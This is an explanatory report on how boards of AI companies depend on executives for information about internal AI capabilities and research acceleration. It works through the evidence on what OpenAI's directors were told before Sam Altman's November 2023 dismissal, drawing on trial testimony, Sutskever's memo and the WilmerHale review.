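# Boards' dependence on management for information about internal AI capabilities

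## What boards do, and what they would have to find out about AI inside the company

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss, and approves the company's largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other senior officers, runs the company day to day. The board oversees management, but most of what directors know about the company comes from management. At a company that develops AI, that information includes what its unreleased models can do and whether they have begun to speed up the company's own research.

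Companies of every kind have some version of this problem. It is serious because there is usually nobody else to oversee management if the directors fail to. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, with the particular task of looking further ahead than executives who may be focused on short-term results.

Most directors are outside directors, who do not work at the company and usually serve part time. Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025) reports that boards of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had an average of 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 were independent, a stock-exchange category that also rules out close ties to the company. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only director who was not independent, so the one director who saw the company from the inside was the person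 the others oversee. The boards met an average of 7.1 times in 2025, down from 8.1 in 2015, and about a third met five times or fewer.

Directors also spend limited time on board work. *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (Sharpe 2013) cites a 2007 survey in which they spent an average of 16 hours a month on it, including preparation and travel. Later figures for listed companies are higher. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora 2025) reports that independent directors' time rose from under 250 to over 300 hours a year within a decade. Spencer Stuart (2024) found 242 hours a year at public companies and 148 at private ones, or less than three hours a week. These are directors' own estimates and the surveys don't agree well, but the private-company figure is probably the better guide to OpenAI, which had not yet sold shares to the public when it added directors in July 2026.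 Directors of a leading AI company may well spend twice as long, but they would still depend on other people to do most of the investigating.

Reformers have spent decades filling boards with outsiders so that directors will stand up to the chief executive. Sharpe concludes that this has also made directors rely more on the chief executive, because outsiders know less about the company.

### How a finding travels to a director

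In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher at an AI company gives an unreleased model ten research problems, each of which would take a skilled colleague several days. The previous model solved one, and the new model solves six overnight.

The researcher is the first person who might not pass the result on. Six out of ten may look like luck or a fault in the test, and a researcher with an experiment to finish may just post it in a chat channel. Suppose the researcher does tell the team lead. The lead reasonably wants a second run, which takes three weeks because other jobs have priority on the chips. The lead then reports "strong gains on research tasks" to the head of research, leaving out both figures, the six and the one. The head of research reads a dozen similar reports that month, all describing strong gains, and has to judge whether this one should go to the board or is routine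 progress.

The chief executive then decides what goes into the board paper. Sharpe argues that this choice tends to favour whatever supports the course the chief executive already prefers, often with no intent to mislead. If the papers for one meeting have just gone out, the finding waits for the next meeting, about seven weeks later at the average pace of S&P 500 boards. Sharpe writes that board packets usually arrive at the last minute, bulky and poorly organised. The packet this director receives includes a line about strong gains on research tasks, with nothing to prompt a question.

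The finding can be lost even though nobody in this chain lied. If each of the four handovers keeps it recognisable four times out of five, it reaches the director in recognisable form about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The four in five is made up, and real handovers are not independent of each other. A chief executive who cares about the subject will get more careful reports from everyone below, while one who would rather not hear about it will get less careful reports without giving any instruction.

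Management can also deliberately conceal information at the same points. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), a paper on the bodies that some AI companies set up to advise or supervise them on ethics, describes how a company may withhold, overemphasise or misrepresent information, hand it over late, or hide it in long documents, intentionally or not. The list applies equally well to boards of directors. A director who receives the vague line on research tasks cannot tell which of these happened.

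Someone has to filter the information that reaches the board, because a board that received every test result from every team would probably learn less than one with a good ten-page summary. Sharpe doubts that a well-meaning chief executive who passed everything on would solve the problem, because directors tend to trust what a person in authority tells them and to accept it without much analysis.

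### Internal capabilities and internal acceleration

Internal capabilities are what a company's models can do inside the company, including models it has not released. They start to matter with internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public release. An average large-company board would meet three or four times in that period. Pistillo adds that staff apparently worked with GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, and with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic, before the public could, and that a company may keep a model internal for the model's whole life. Stix and colleagues expect this to become more common. AI researchers are the scarcest labour these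 companies have, so a model that can do their work is very valuable inside the company, and holding it back keeps competitors from learning about it.

Internal acceleration is the speed-up of a company's own AI research that comes from using its own models. It is easy to confuse with what the models can do, how much they are used, and how fast research is moving overall. A model may be capable of research that nobody has yet asked it to do. Researchers may run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) all day without speeding up progress, because the bottleneck is chips for the large training runs. And research may speed up for reasons unrelated to the company's models, such as buying more chips or hiring more people.

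A director will hear about a product launch even if no executive mentions it, because customers use the product and reporters write about it. At OpenAI, a board committee can also hold back a release, so someone has to bring the decision to directors. When AI speeds up a company's own research, there may be no customer, press report or release decision to alert the board. Researchers finish many small jobs sooner than they used to, and the main result, a better model some months early, looks much like the result of good ideas or a bigger budget.

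*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces an unusually candid post from September 2026 by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. Sottiaux called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that higher productivity had moved some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, and it concerns product plans more than research. The post appeared after Astra's release, when the head start it describes was already over.

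Outsiders learned a good deal that autumn. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting the threshold requires capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR, an outside evaluator that had just investigated the matter at Anthropic, and took METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already met the threshold. According to the summary by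 Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report's central estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

By late 2026, a director of OpenAI or Anthropic could learn from public documents that something was happening with AI inside the company. Relying on them would be a mistake. OpenAI chose to publish its report, and METR could write its report because Anthropic gave it access, though Anthropic then redacted parts of the text. A company that disclosed nothing voluntarily and was not offering shares to the public would leave its directors without such documents.

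### Access, accuracy, assimilation

Sharpe sorts the information problems of boards under three words.

The problem of access is that directors do not get the information. A chief executive can draw on sources throughout the company at any time, while the board relies mainly on the chief executive. Sharpe adds that many managers do not give the board the measures they use themselves. According to Liberty, OpenAI has tracked one such measure, the number of experiments per active experimenter, since January 2025. OpenAI described the trend publicly in September 2026. In the twenty months between, a director would have seen it only if someone inside the company had offered it, or if the director had known it existed and asked.

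The information a board receives may be distorted even if every statement in it is true. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports mixed OpenAI figures from November 2026. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and handled 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of finished models. An executive who wanted to avoid alarming the board could report only the last figure, while one who wanted money for more chips could report only the first two.

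Assimilation is the problem of having accurate information but being unable to make sense of it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts the time agents spend running, in eight-hour units, whatever the results. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures. A director with ten minutes for the item could easily conclude that research was going three times as fast, and few directors have the background to spot the error unaided. In Spencer Stuart's count, 31% of independent directors at S&P 500 companies are current or former chief executives, and another 28% come from finance.

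Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Sending directors every internal measurement would give them better access to information, but also far more to digest in the same few hours.

### OpenAI's structure

Much of the evidence about boards and AI comes from OpenAI, whose legal form is unusual. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research. In 2023, therefore, a nonprofit board controlled a fast-growing commercial business. The company reorganised on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that must advance a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. The Foundation started with 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it controls the Group through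 special rights to appoint every director and to replace them at any time.

At the reorganisation, the two boards had nearly the same members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sat only on the Foundation's board and attended the Group's as a non-voting observer, and a second director was to make the same move within a year. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards in July 2026. The Foundation's board gives the mission legal protection that an ordinary company lacks, but it does not add a second source of information if both boards read papers from the same executives.

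### The question

The question is whether a board or a safety committee can find out that the company's own AI is speeding up its research if executives, who decide what reaches the boardroom, have not reported it. A board can be entitled to information it does not have, or have information it cannot act on.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that its safety committee can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership". That is a strong formal power, but somebody on the committee has to think of the question, and the leadership writes the answer. Howard Schultz also had every formal right to information when he chaired Starbucks's board, and he had far more background than most directors because he had run the company. He still missed its strategic missteps, and later admitted "I should have known more", as Sharpe quotes him.

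In 2001 the directors of Tyco, an American conglomerate, knew about a programme of loans to executives that later became a public scandal. Sharpe writes that they never looked into the terms or whether Dennis Kozlowski, then chief executive, had paid the money back.

Acceleration would make it harder for a board to act than it was at Tyco, because there may be no launch to postpone. The directors would have to tell the company to change how its researchers use its models, against the advice of executives who understand the subject better. They can also replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do in November 2023. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) urges caution about the early reports of that crisis, but says the crisis shows that information gaps between a board and senior management can have extreme consequences.

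## What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples, and Altman testified in 2026 that the directors gave him none in private either, according to The Verge's running log of a trial that year, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

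The examples came out gradually, beginning with some that newspapers printed within weeks. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, described more on a podcast in May 2024. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from a book on OpenAI with several others. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and people with first-hand knowledge testified. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid.

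The board that dismissed Altman had six members, three of whom worked at the company: Altman himself, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. When witnesses say that "the board" did not know something, they generally mean the outside directors.

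None of the witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman came back. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, has since founded a rival AI company. Altman was a defendant. Testifying under oath discourages lying, but witnesses may still misremember conversations from 2022.

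### Silence

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the outside directors in advance. Toner said so on a podcast (Fortune, 2024) and again in a recorded deposition that a jury watched two years later. She had found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

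Zilis testified in person that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*). According to The Verge's log, this was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. Her ties to Musk matter less here because Altman appears to accept the lack of communication.

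Sam Altman's defence is that the ChatGPT launch did not look important enough to report. The essay *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes his 2024 reply that OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releases. This fits a report in The Atlantic, cited in the essay, that some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

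The essay concludes that the silence would be misconduct only if it broke a rule or expectation the board had set, and that nobody had made such a rule public. Zilis's later testimony is some evidence of such an expectation, since it shows that directors objected. But they objected after the launch, which does not prove they had asked beforehand to be told about such things.

In Sharpe's terms, this is mainly a problem of access. If Altman is right about the release plan, it was also partly a failure of assimilation, because the directors had most of the technical facts but, like nearly everyone at OpenAI, did not foresee how many people would want to use the product. In either case, the silence concerned a business decision rather than a hidden capability, since ChatGPT was a new interface to a model that developers could already use.

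The second omission involved an unreleased model, GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review risky releases. Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India before the DSB had approved the test, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt. Hagey writes that the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test.

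Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, blames Altman both for allowing the test and for keeping quiet about it. Only the second charge concerns candour. Mowshowitz also argues that the lapse was serious because the chatbot's behaviour in the test entered the data used to train later models, plausibly permanently, though that effect is speculative. Still, the DSB could not usefully review the test after it had happened, and a board unaware of the breach could not ask how to prevent another.

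The evidence for the India episode is weaker than for ChatGPT because Hagey relied on insiders who were not under oath. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an article from the time of the trial, calls the Indian deployment one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Here too, the directors lacked information. They knew that GPT-4 existed and were discussing its release, but did not know that some members of the public were already using it.

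The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. In Hagey's account, they began to find out in summer 2023, when one of them overheard a conversation about the fund at a dinner party. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

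According to Lopatto and Field, Altman said under oath that he never received money from the fund and held the position temporarily. He said he held it because he was the only member of the executive team without shares in OpenAI, and putting anyone else in the role would have had bad tax consequences. OpenAI had given a slightly different reason in February 2024, that using Altman's name was the easiest way to get started quickly. By April 2024 he no longer owned the fund. Both reasons can be true, but neither explains why he did not tell the directors about his role.

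Toner's stronger charge, that Altman told the directors he had no financial interest in OpenAI, is harder to establish. The essay on her interview reports finding no public statement in which he denied any such interest. He told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in the company, which was true. The evidence for what he told directors in private is Toner's account. If he only kept quiet about the fund, the board lacked information. If he also told the directors that he had no financial interest, he may have given them false information as well, depending on whether owning a fund without profiting from it counts as an interest.

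### False statements

In the winter of 2022, the directors were considering three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the still-unreleased GPT-4. Altman told them that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

This is the clearest example of what Sharpe calls a problem of accuracy. The directors had information on the right subject, but two-thirds of it was wrong. This account comes from Hagey's insiders, not from sworn testimony. Toner said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She gave no details, and the 2024 essay described her claim as potentially serious but unsupported. Hagey's report a year later provided a specific case consistent with it.

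Altman may have made an honest mistake. A chief executive who hears that a committee is considering three items and seems happy could easily tell the board that all three have passed. Either way, the directors would have gone on to discuss the release believing that a safety check had taken place.

Toner could catch the error because the statement was definite, and somebody could look up whether the DSB had approved an enhancement. If Altman had told the directors that the DSB was comfortable with the general direction, there would have been little to look up. The line about "strong gains on research tasks" in the previous section's invented board paper is vague in the same way, and most honest summaries of research progress probably are too.

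Even a correct list of approvals would have given the directors limited information. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who read "approved" in late 2022 would also have needed to know how careful the review had been. The directors would have faced this problem of assimilation whether or not Altman was honest.

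The best-supported false statement in the case is one Altman made to Murati, an executive, and not to the board. Murati said in her recorded deposition that he had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, The Verge). She then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

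Murati was under oath, had heard the statement herself, and had gone to Kwon, who was supposed to have given the advice. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, which would also explain the mismatch, but Murati did not think so. She is also a more persuasive witness than a simple opponent of Altman would be because, according to Khaleej Times, she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors in 2023 to justify removing him.

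Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. It is less clear whether the model was released without a DSB review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was and asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume so when giving an opinion, but that assumption is not evidence. Mowshowitz, who believes Altman deserved to be fired, thinks skipping the review of this model was "not crazy" and objects only to the false account of the legal advice.

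No director was in the conversation, and the directors heard about the episode through a memo that Sutskever compiled in 2023, largely from Murati's screenshots. If Murati had believed Altman and told the directors in good faith that the lawyers saw no need for a review, they would have received a false report from an honest executive, and judging her character would not have helped them. She could find the mistake because she worked with the general counsel and knew to ask him, whereas an outside director would have had to suspect something first.

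### Different accounts to different people

In October 2023 Toner and Altman were in dispute over a paper she had co-written that contained some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Altman wanted her off the board. According to Hagey's reporting, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave. McCauley had not said this, and the directors found this out when they compared their separate conversations with him.

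Early newspaper reports differed on how seriously Altman had misled the other directors. The New York Times reported that McCauley called Altman's claim "absolutely false" when they asked her about it, while the Wall Street Journal wrote more cautiously that he had left a misleading perception. The 2024 essay called the evidence equivocal, partly because Toner was then the only named person to accuse Altman of lying to remove her.

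McCauley's testimony strengthens the case that Altman misled the board. According to the article on OpenAI's safety record, she discussed how he did so, including the false account of her own wishes. She knows what she wanted, but she wasn't present when Altman spoke to Sutskever, so she can't say firsthand whether Altman misreported her wishes or Sutskever misunderstood him. Sutskever heard Altman directly, and he confirmed at the trial that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

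This is again a problem of accuracy, but a director cannot detect it alone. Sutskever had heard a plausible statement about a colleague, and nothing in it was odd enough to make him check it. The directors could discover the inaccuracy only by talking to each other without going through Altman.

Murati described the same habit in Altman's dealings with executives. She testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Hagey reports, for example, that Altman promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set the company's research direction. According to Mowshowitz's summary, this led to months of lost productivity. If the board had asked each of them about the research plan that year, it might have received two sincere but incompatible answers.

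The Mendocino Voice reports McCauley's testimony that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied the dishonesty. If that is right, the directors could not have solved their problem by going around Altman to the next layer of managers. McCauley summarized the board's position by saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

### What Altman and OpenAI answered

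Altman's answers have mostly been general, except for his replies on ChatGPT and the fund. After the 2024 podcast, he said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson' in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that on the witness stand in May 2026 he rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and said "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" when speaking about the directors who had dismissed him.

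Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied to the podcast for OpenAI. In a statement that Slashdot reproduces, he said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to an outside review, which had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding concerns the old board's motives and doesn't settle whether Altman told the directors about the fund or India.

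The main disagreement is over what the episodes show together. Toner said on the podcast that Altman could always give an innocuous explanation for any single case, and that after years of this the four directors who voted to dismiss him no longer believed what he told them. Her reasoning has some force, because a series of innocent accidents becomes less likely as it gets longer. But his critics chose which episodes to make public, after they had begun to distrust him. Almost any chief executive who deals with a board for several years will forget to mention some things and get others wrong, and nobody has counted how often that happens at comparable companies.

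The ChatGPT and fund episodes don't depend much on this argument, since Altman's own explanations more or less assume that the board hadn't been told. Murati's testimony is also credible without it. The claims about India and the three enhancements rely more on the pattern, and a reader who distrusts Hagey's unnamed insiders could reasonably set those claims aside.

### The Q* reports

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and had not been able to see the letter. The report connected the letter with an unreleased project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), in which a model with a great deal of computing power could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren.

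The Verge soon published a denial from another unnamed source, who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

Later evidence supports the second half of the denial, and people with opposite views of the dismissal agree that Q* did not cause it. Fortune reported in 2024 that Toner disputed that a technical advance had frightened the board, and the outside review ruled out the pace of development as a reason. At the trial, Toner said the reasons were Altman's resistance to oversight and doubts about his honesty.

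The reason for Altman's dismissal does not establish whether the letter existed or whether the outside directors knew about Q*, because a board can know of a research advance and dismiss its chief executive for something else. Sutskever ran research and Altman and Brockman ran the company, so half the directors were well placed to know about the work without any letter. The public evidence does not show what the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, knew about it.

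This uncertainty makes the story almost useless as a test of whether news of a hidden capability can reach a board. Researchers may have warned the directors by letter without going through executives, written a letter that never arrived, or written no letter at all.

Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* recounts how Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, received access in August 2022 to the unreleased model that became GPT-4. Labenz spent weeks testing it and grew worried about how easily it could be misused. He contacted a director, who was responsible for overseeing the company but turned out not to have tried the model. The account involves no concealment, and the director could presumably have asked for access.

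The OpenAI case shows very little about whether managers would hide from a board that AI was speeding up their laboratory's research. Q* is the only reported episode in which the news was an unreleased capability, and that capability, solving school mathematics, falls far short of speeding up research. In 2023 models could do hardly any of a researcher's work, so Altman had almost no such acceleration to report or conceal.

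One person could also have told a director in a sentence about the launch, the test in India or the missing approvals. The employee in the hallway only had to ask whether the director knew about the test in India. An employee who had noticed that experiments were taking a third less time than in the spring would have found it harder to explain why a director should care, and might not have thought it worth mentioning.

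## How the directors checked what they were told, and why it did not suffice

A director who hears something in a hallway has to check it against a source that does not depend on the person who said it, such as a written record or a witness. The director can also ask another executive, but the value of the answer depends on where that executive got the information.

Suppose a director is undecided about a claim, and each colleague is right four times out of five (the numbers are invented). If two colleagues who found out separately both confirm the claim, the director can be about 94% confident in it. If the second colleague only repeats what the first one said, the director can be only 80% confident, however certain they both sound.

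Murati checked one of Altman's statements by asking Kwon whether he had given the legal advice that Altman attributed to him. OpenAI's outside directors also did some checking of this kind, such as comparing their separate conversations with Altman. But much of the written evidence they had in November 2023 came from a single executive and reached them through another.

### The memo

Ilya Sutskever explained under oath, in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, how he came to write his memo on Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already told the three outside directors that he thought Altman lied and set executives against each other. While they were discussing Altman, one of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. The directors wanted evidence for his claims, so he put together the 52-page memo.

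Sutskever sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. When the lawyer asked what harm a leak would have done, he could name only "a generalized concern". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever believed that the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time he did not think it could be done. He was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023 for various reasons, leaving a board of six on which four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

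Sutskever sat on the board and knew the company's research as well as anyone. His long wait suggests that what a board is told depends partly on its power to act. An insider who expects the directors to side with the chief executive takes a large risk by speaking to them and gains little.

The memo is hard to explain as a favour to Toner. He had not spoken with her or McCauley often in 2023, thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper that annoyed Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board.

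### One main source

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. A screenshot is better evidence than a recollection because it preserves what somebody wrote at the time. But Murati chose which messages to pass on, and 52 pages from one person are closer to a single source than to dozens. Toner said in 2024 that two executives had brought the board their concerns, with documents. They were probably Sutskever and Murati, in which case the directors had two witnesses, but most of Sutskever's evidence had come from Murati.

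Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever and asked whom he had contacted. He had not spoken to Kwon about the advice on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and no longer remembered whether Kwon had been general counsel at the time. Murati had told him a story about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim about Brockman's own career, or speak to Diane Yoon, who the memo said had been at meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

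The weakness is clearest with GPT-4 Turbo, the model about which Altman allegedly made a false statement to Murati. Somebody must have known whether the DSB had reviewed it, but Sutskever testified that he did not know. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, though "back then, I thought I knew it".

The memo suggested that the directors talk to other people, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. The memo also named Peter Welinder as a witness, but as far as Sutskever knew, no director had spoken to him.

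The memo's claims could still be true even though they were badly checked. Murati later repeated under oath what she had said about Kwon, and Sutskever knew first-hand of at least one episode, because Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy, who was defending OpenAI, had good reason to make the memo look flimsy, and asked more about how Sutskever had checked his claims than about whether they were false.

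Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both could have made him more willing to concede points to Eddy. But the concessions embarrass him, and he did not take back the memo's conclusions. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He now regards secondhand knowledge as useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

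### The risk of asking

Further investigation would have meant questioning people who worked for Altman. Besides Brockman, the deposition names six whom Sutskever or the directors could have approached: Kwon, Lightcap, Yoon, Welinder, McGrew and Ryder. If each had a one in ten chance of telling Altman about the questioning, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. The one in ten figure is a guess, and may well be too low for executives who saw him every week. Brockman resigned in support of Altman on the day of the dismissal and would presumably have told him at once.

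An early warning would have given Altman time to act first. He was already trying to get Toner off the board, and without her the vote would have been three against two, so one director changing sides could have saved him. Keeping quiet protected the majority, but it also left the directors with a case they found convincing and could not easily show to anyone else. Publishing the messages would probably have exposed Murati as the source just as they were making her interim chief executive.

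Fear of discovery does not explain everything the directors and Sutskever left undone. Sutskever gave it as his reason for keeping the memo from Altman, but he had not thought of asking colleagues. Some checks would also have been fairly safe. A director could have asked for the DSB's decisions on every model released that year, and Altman would have learned only that a director was reading the files.

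A request for records is safest if the board makes it every quarter, whether or not it suspects anything, because a board that starts asking only once it distrusts the chief executive reveals its suspicions.

The directors could also have put Altman on leave, announced an inquiry and interviewed everyone openly. That would have removed the need for secrecy and given him a chance to answer. But it might have set off the same revolt a few weeks earlier, when the board had even less evidence.

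### Five days in November

For a board, knowing that something is wrong and being able to act on it are separate problems. On paper, OpenAI's directors had all the power they needed. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, and the board could dismiss the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He found out five to ten minutes beforehand. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company the same day, and Pachocki and two other researchers left with him.

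The executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit set up to make AI safe could in principle take that view. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think this was one of them.

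Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by then, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but had little warning of the dismissal. It announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, which gave OpenAI's staff an obvious place to go. On Monday 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening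 to leave unless the board resigned.

Sutskever signed it too. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he testified at the trial that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, a surprising misjudgement for someone who worked with them every day. The outside directors, who visited mainly for board meetings, had even less chance of predicting their reaction.

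The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and he returned as chief executive the next day, initially without his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined him.

Throughout these days the directors declined to give examples of what Altman had done. ABC News still called his exit "unexplained" almost four months later, in Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024). Murati criticised how the directors had removed him and pressed them for a justification. By Sunday she, Kwon and Lightcap were pushing for a new board. The directors had thus lost the support of Murati, their main source, and of two people who could have confirmed or corrected what she said.

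Better evidence may not have saved the board. It would probably have helped the directors persuade Microsoft and some of the executives, who had to decide within days whom to believe. But Murati already knew most of what was in the memo and still wanted Altman to stay. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors never published their evidence, so nobody knows how many employees it would have dissuaded from signing the letter, but it seems likely that at least hundreds would have signed anyway.

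The same weakness would matter if a board learned that AI was speeding up the company's research and wanted to slow it down. Four directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, but they need researchers' continuing cooperation to limit how those researchers use their models. Researchers might accept such a limit more readily than the loss of a popular leader, especially if the board could show them its reasons, but directors who had only a secret memo could not do so.

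### The WilmerHale review

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI announced the outcome three months later. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The old directors could hardly have run an investigation on that scale without Altman noticing.

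WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry and "without a full inquiry or an opportunity for Mr. Altman to address" its concerns. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever later said that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters.

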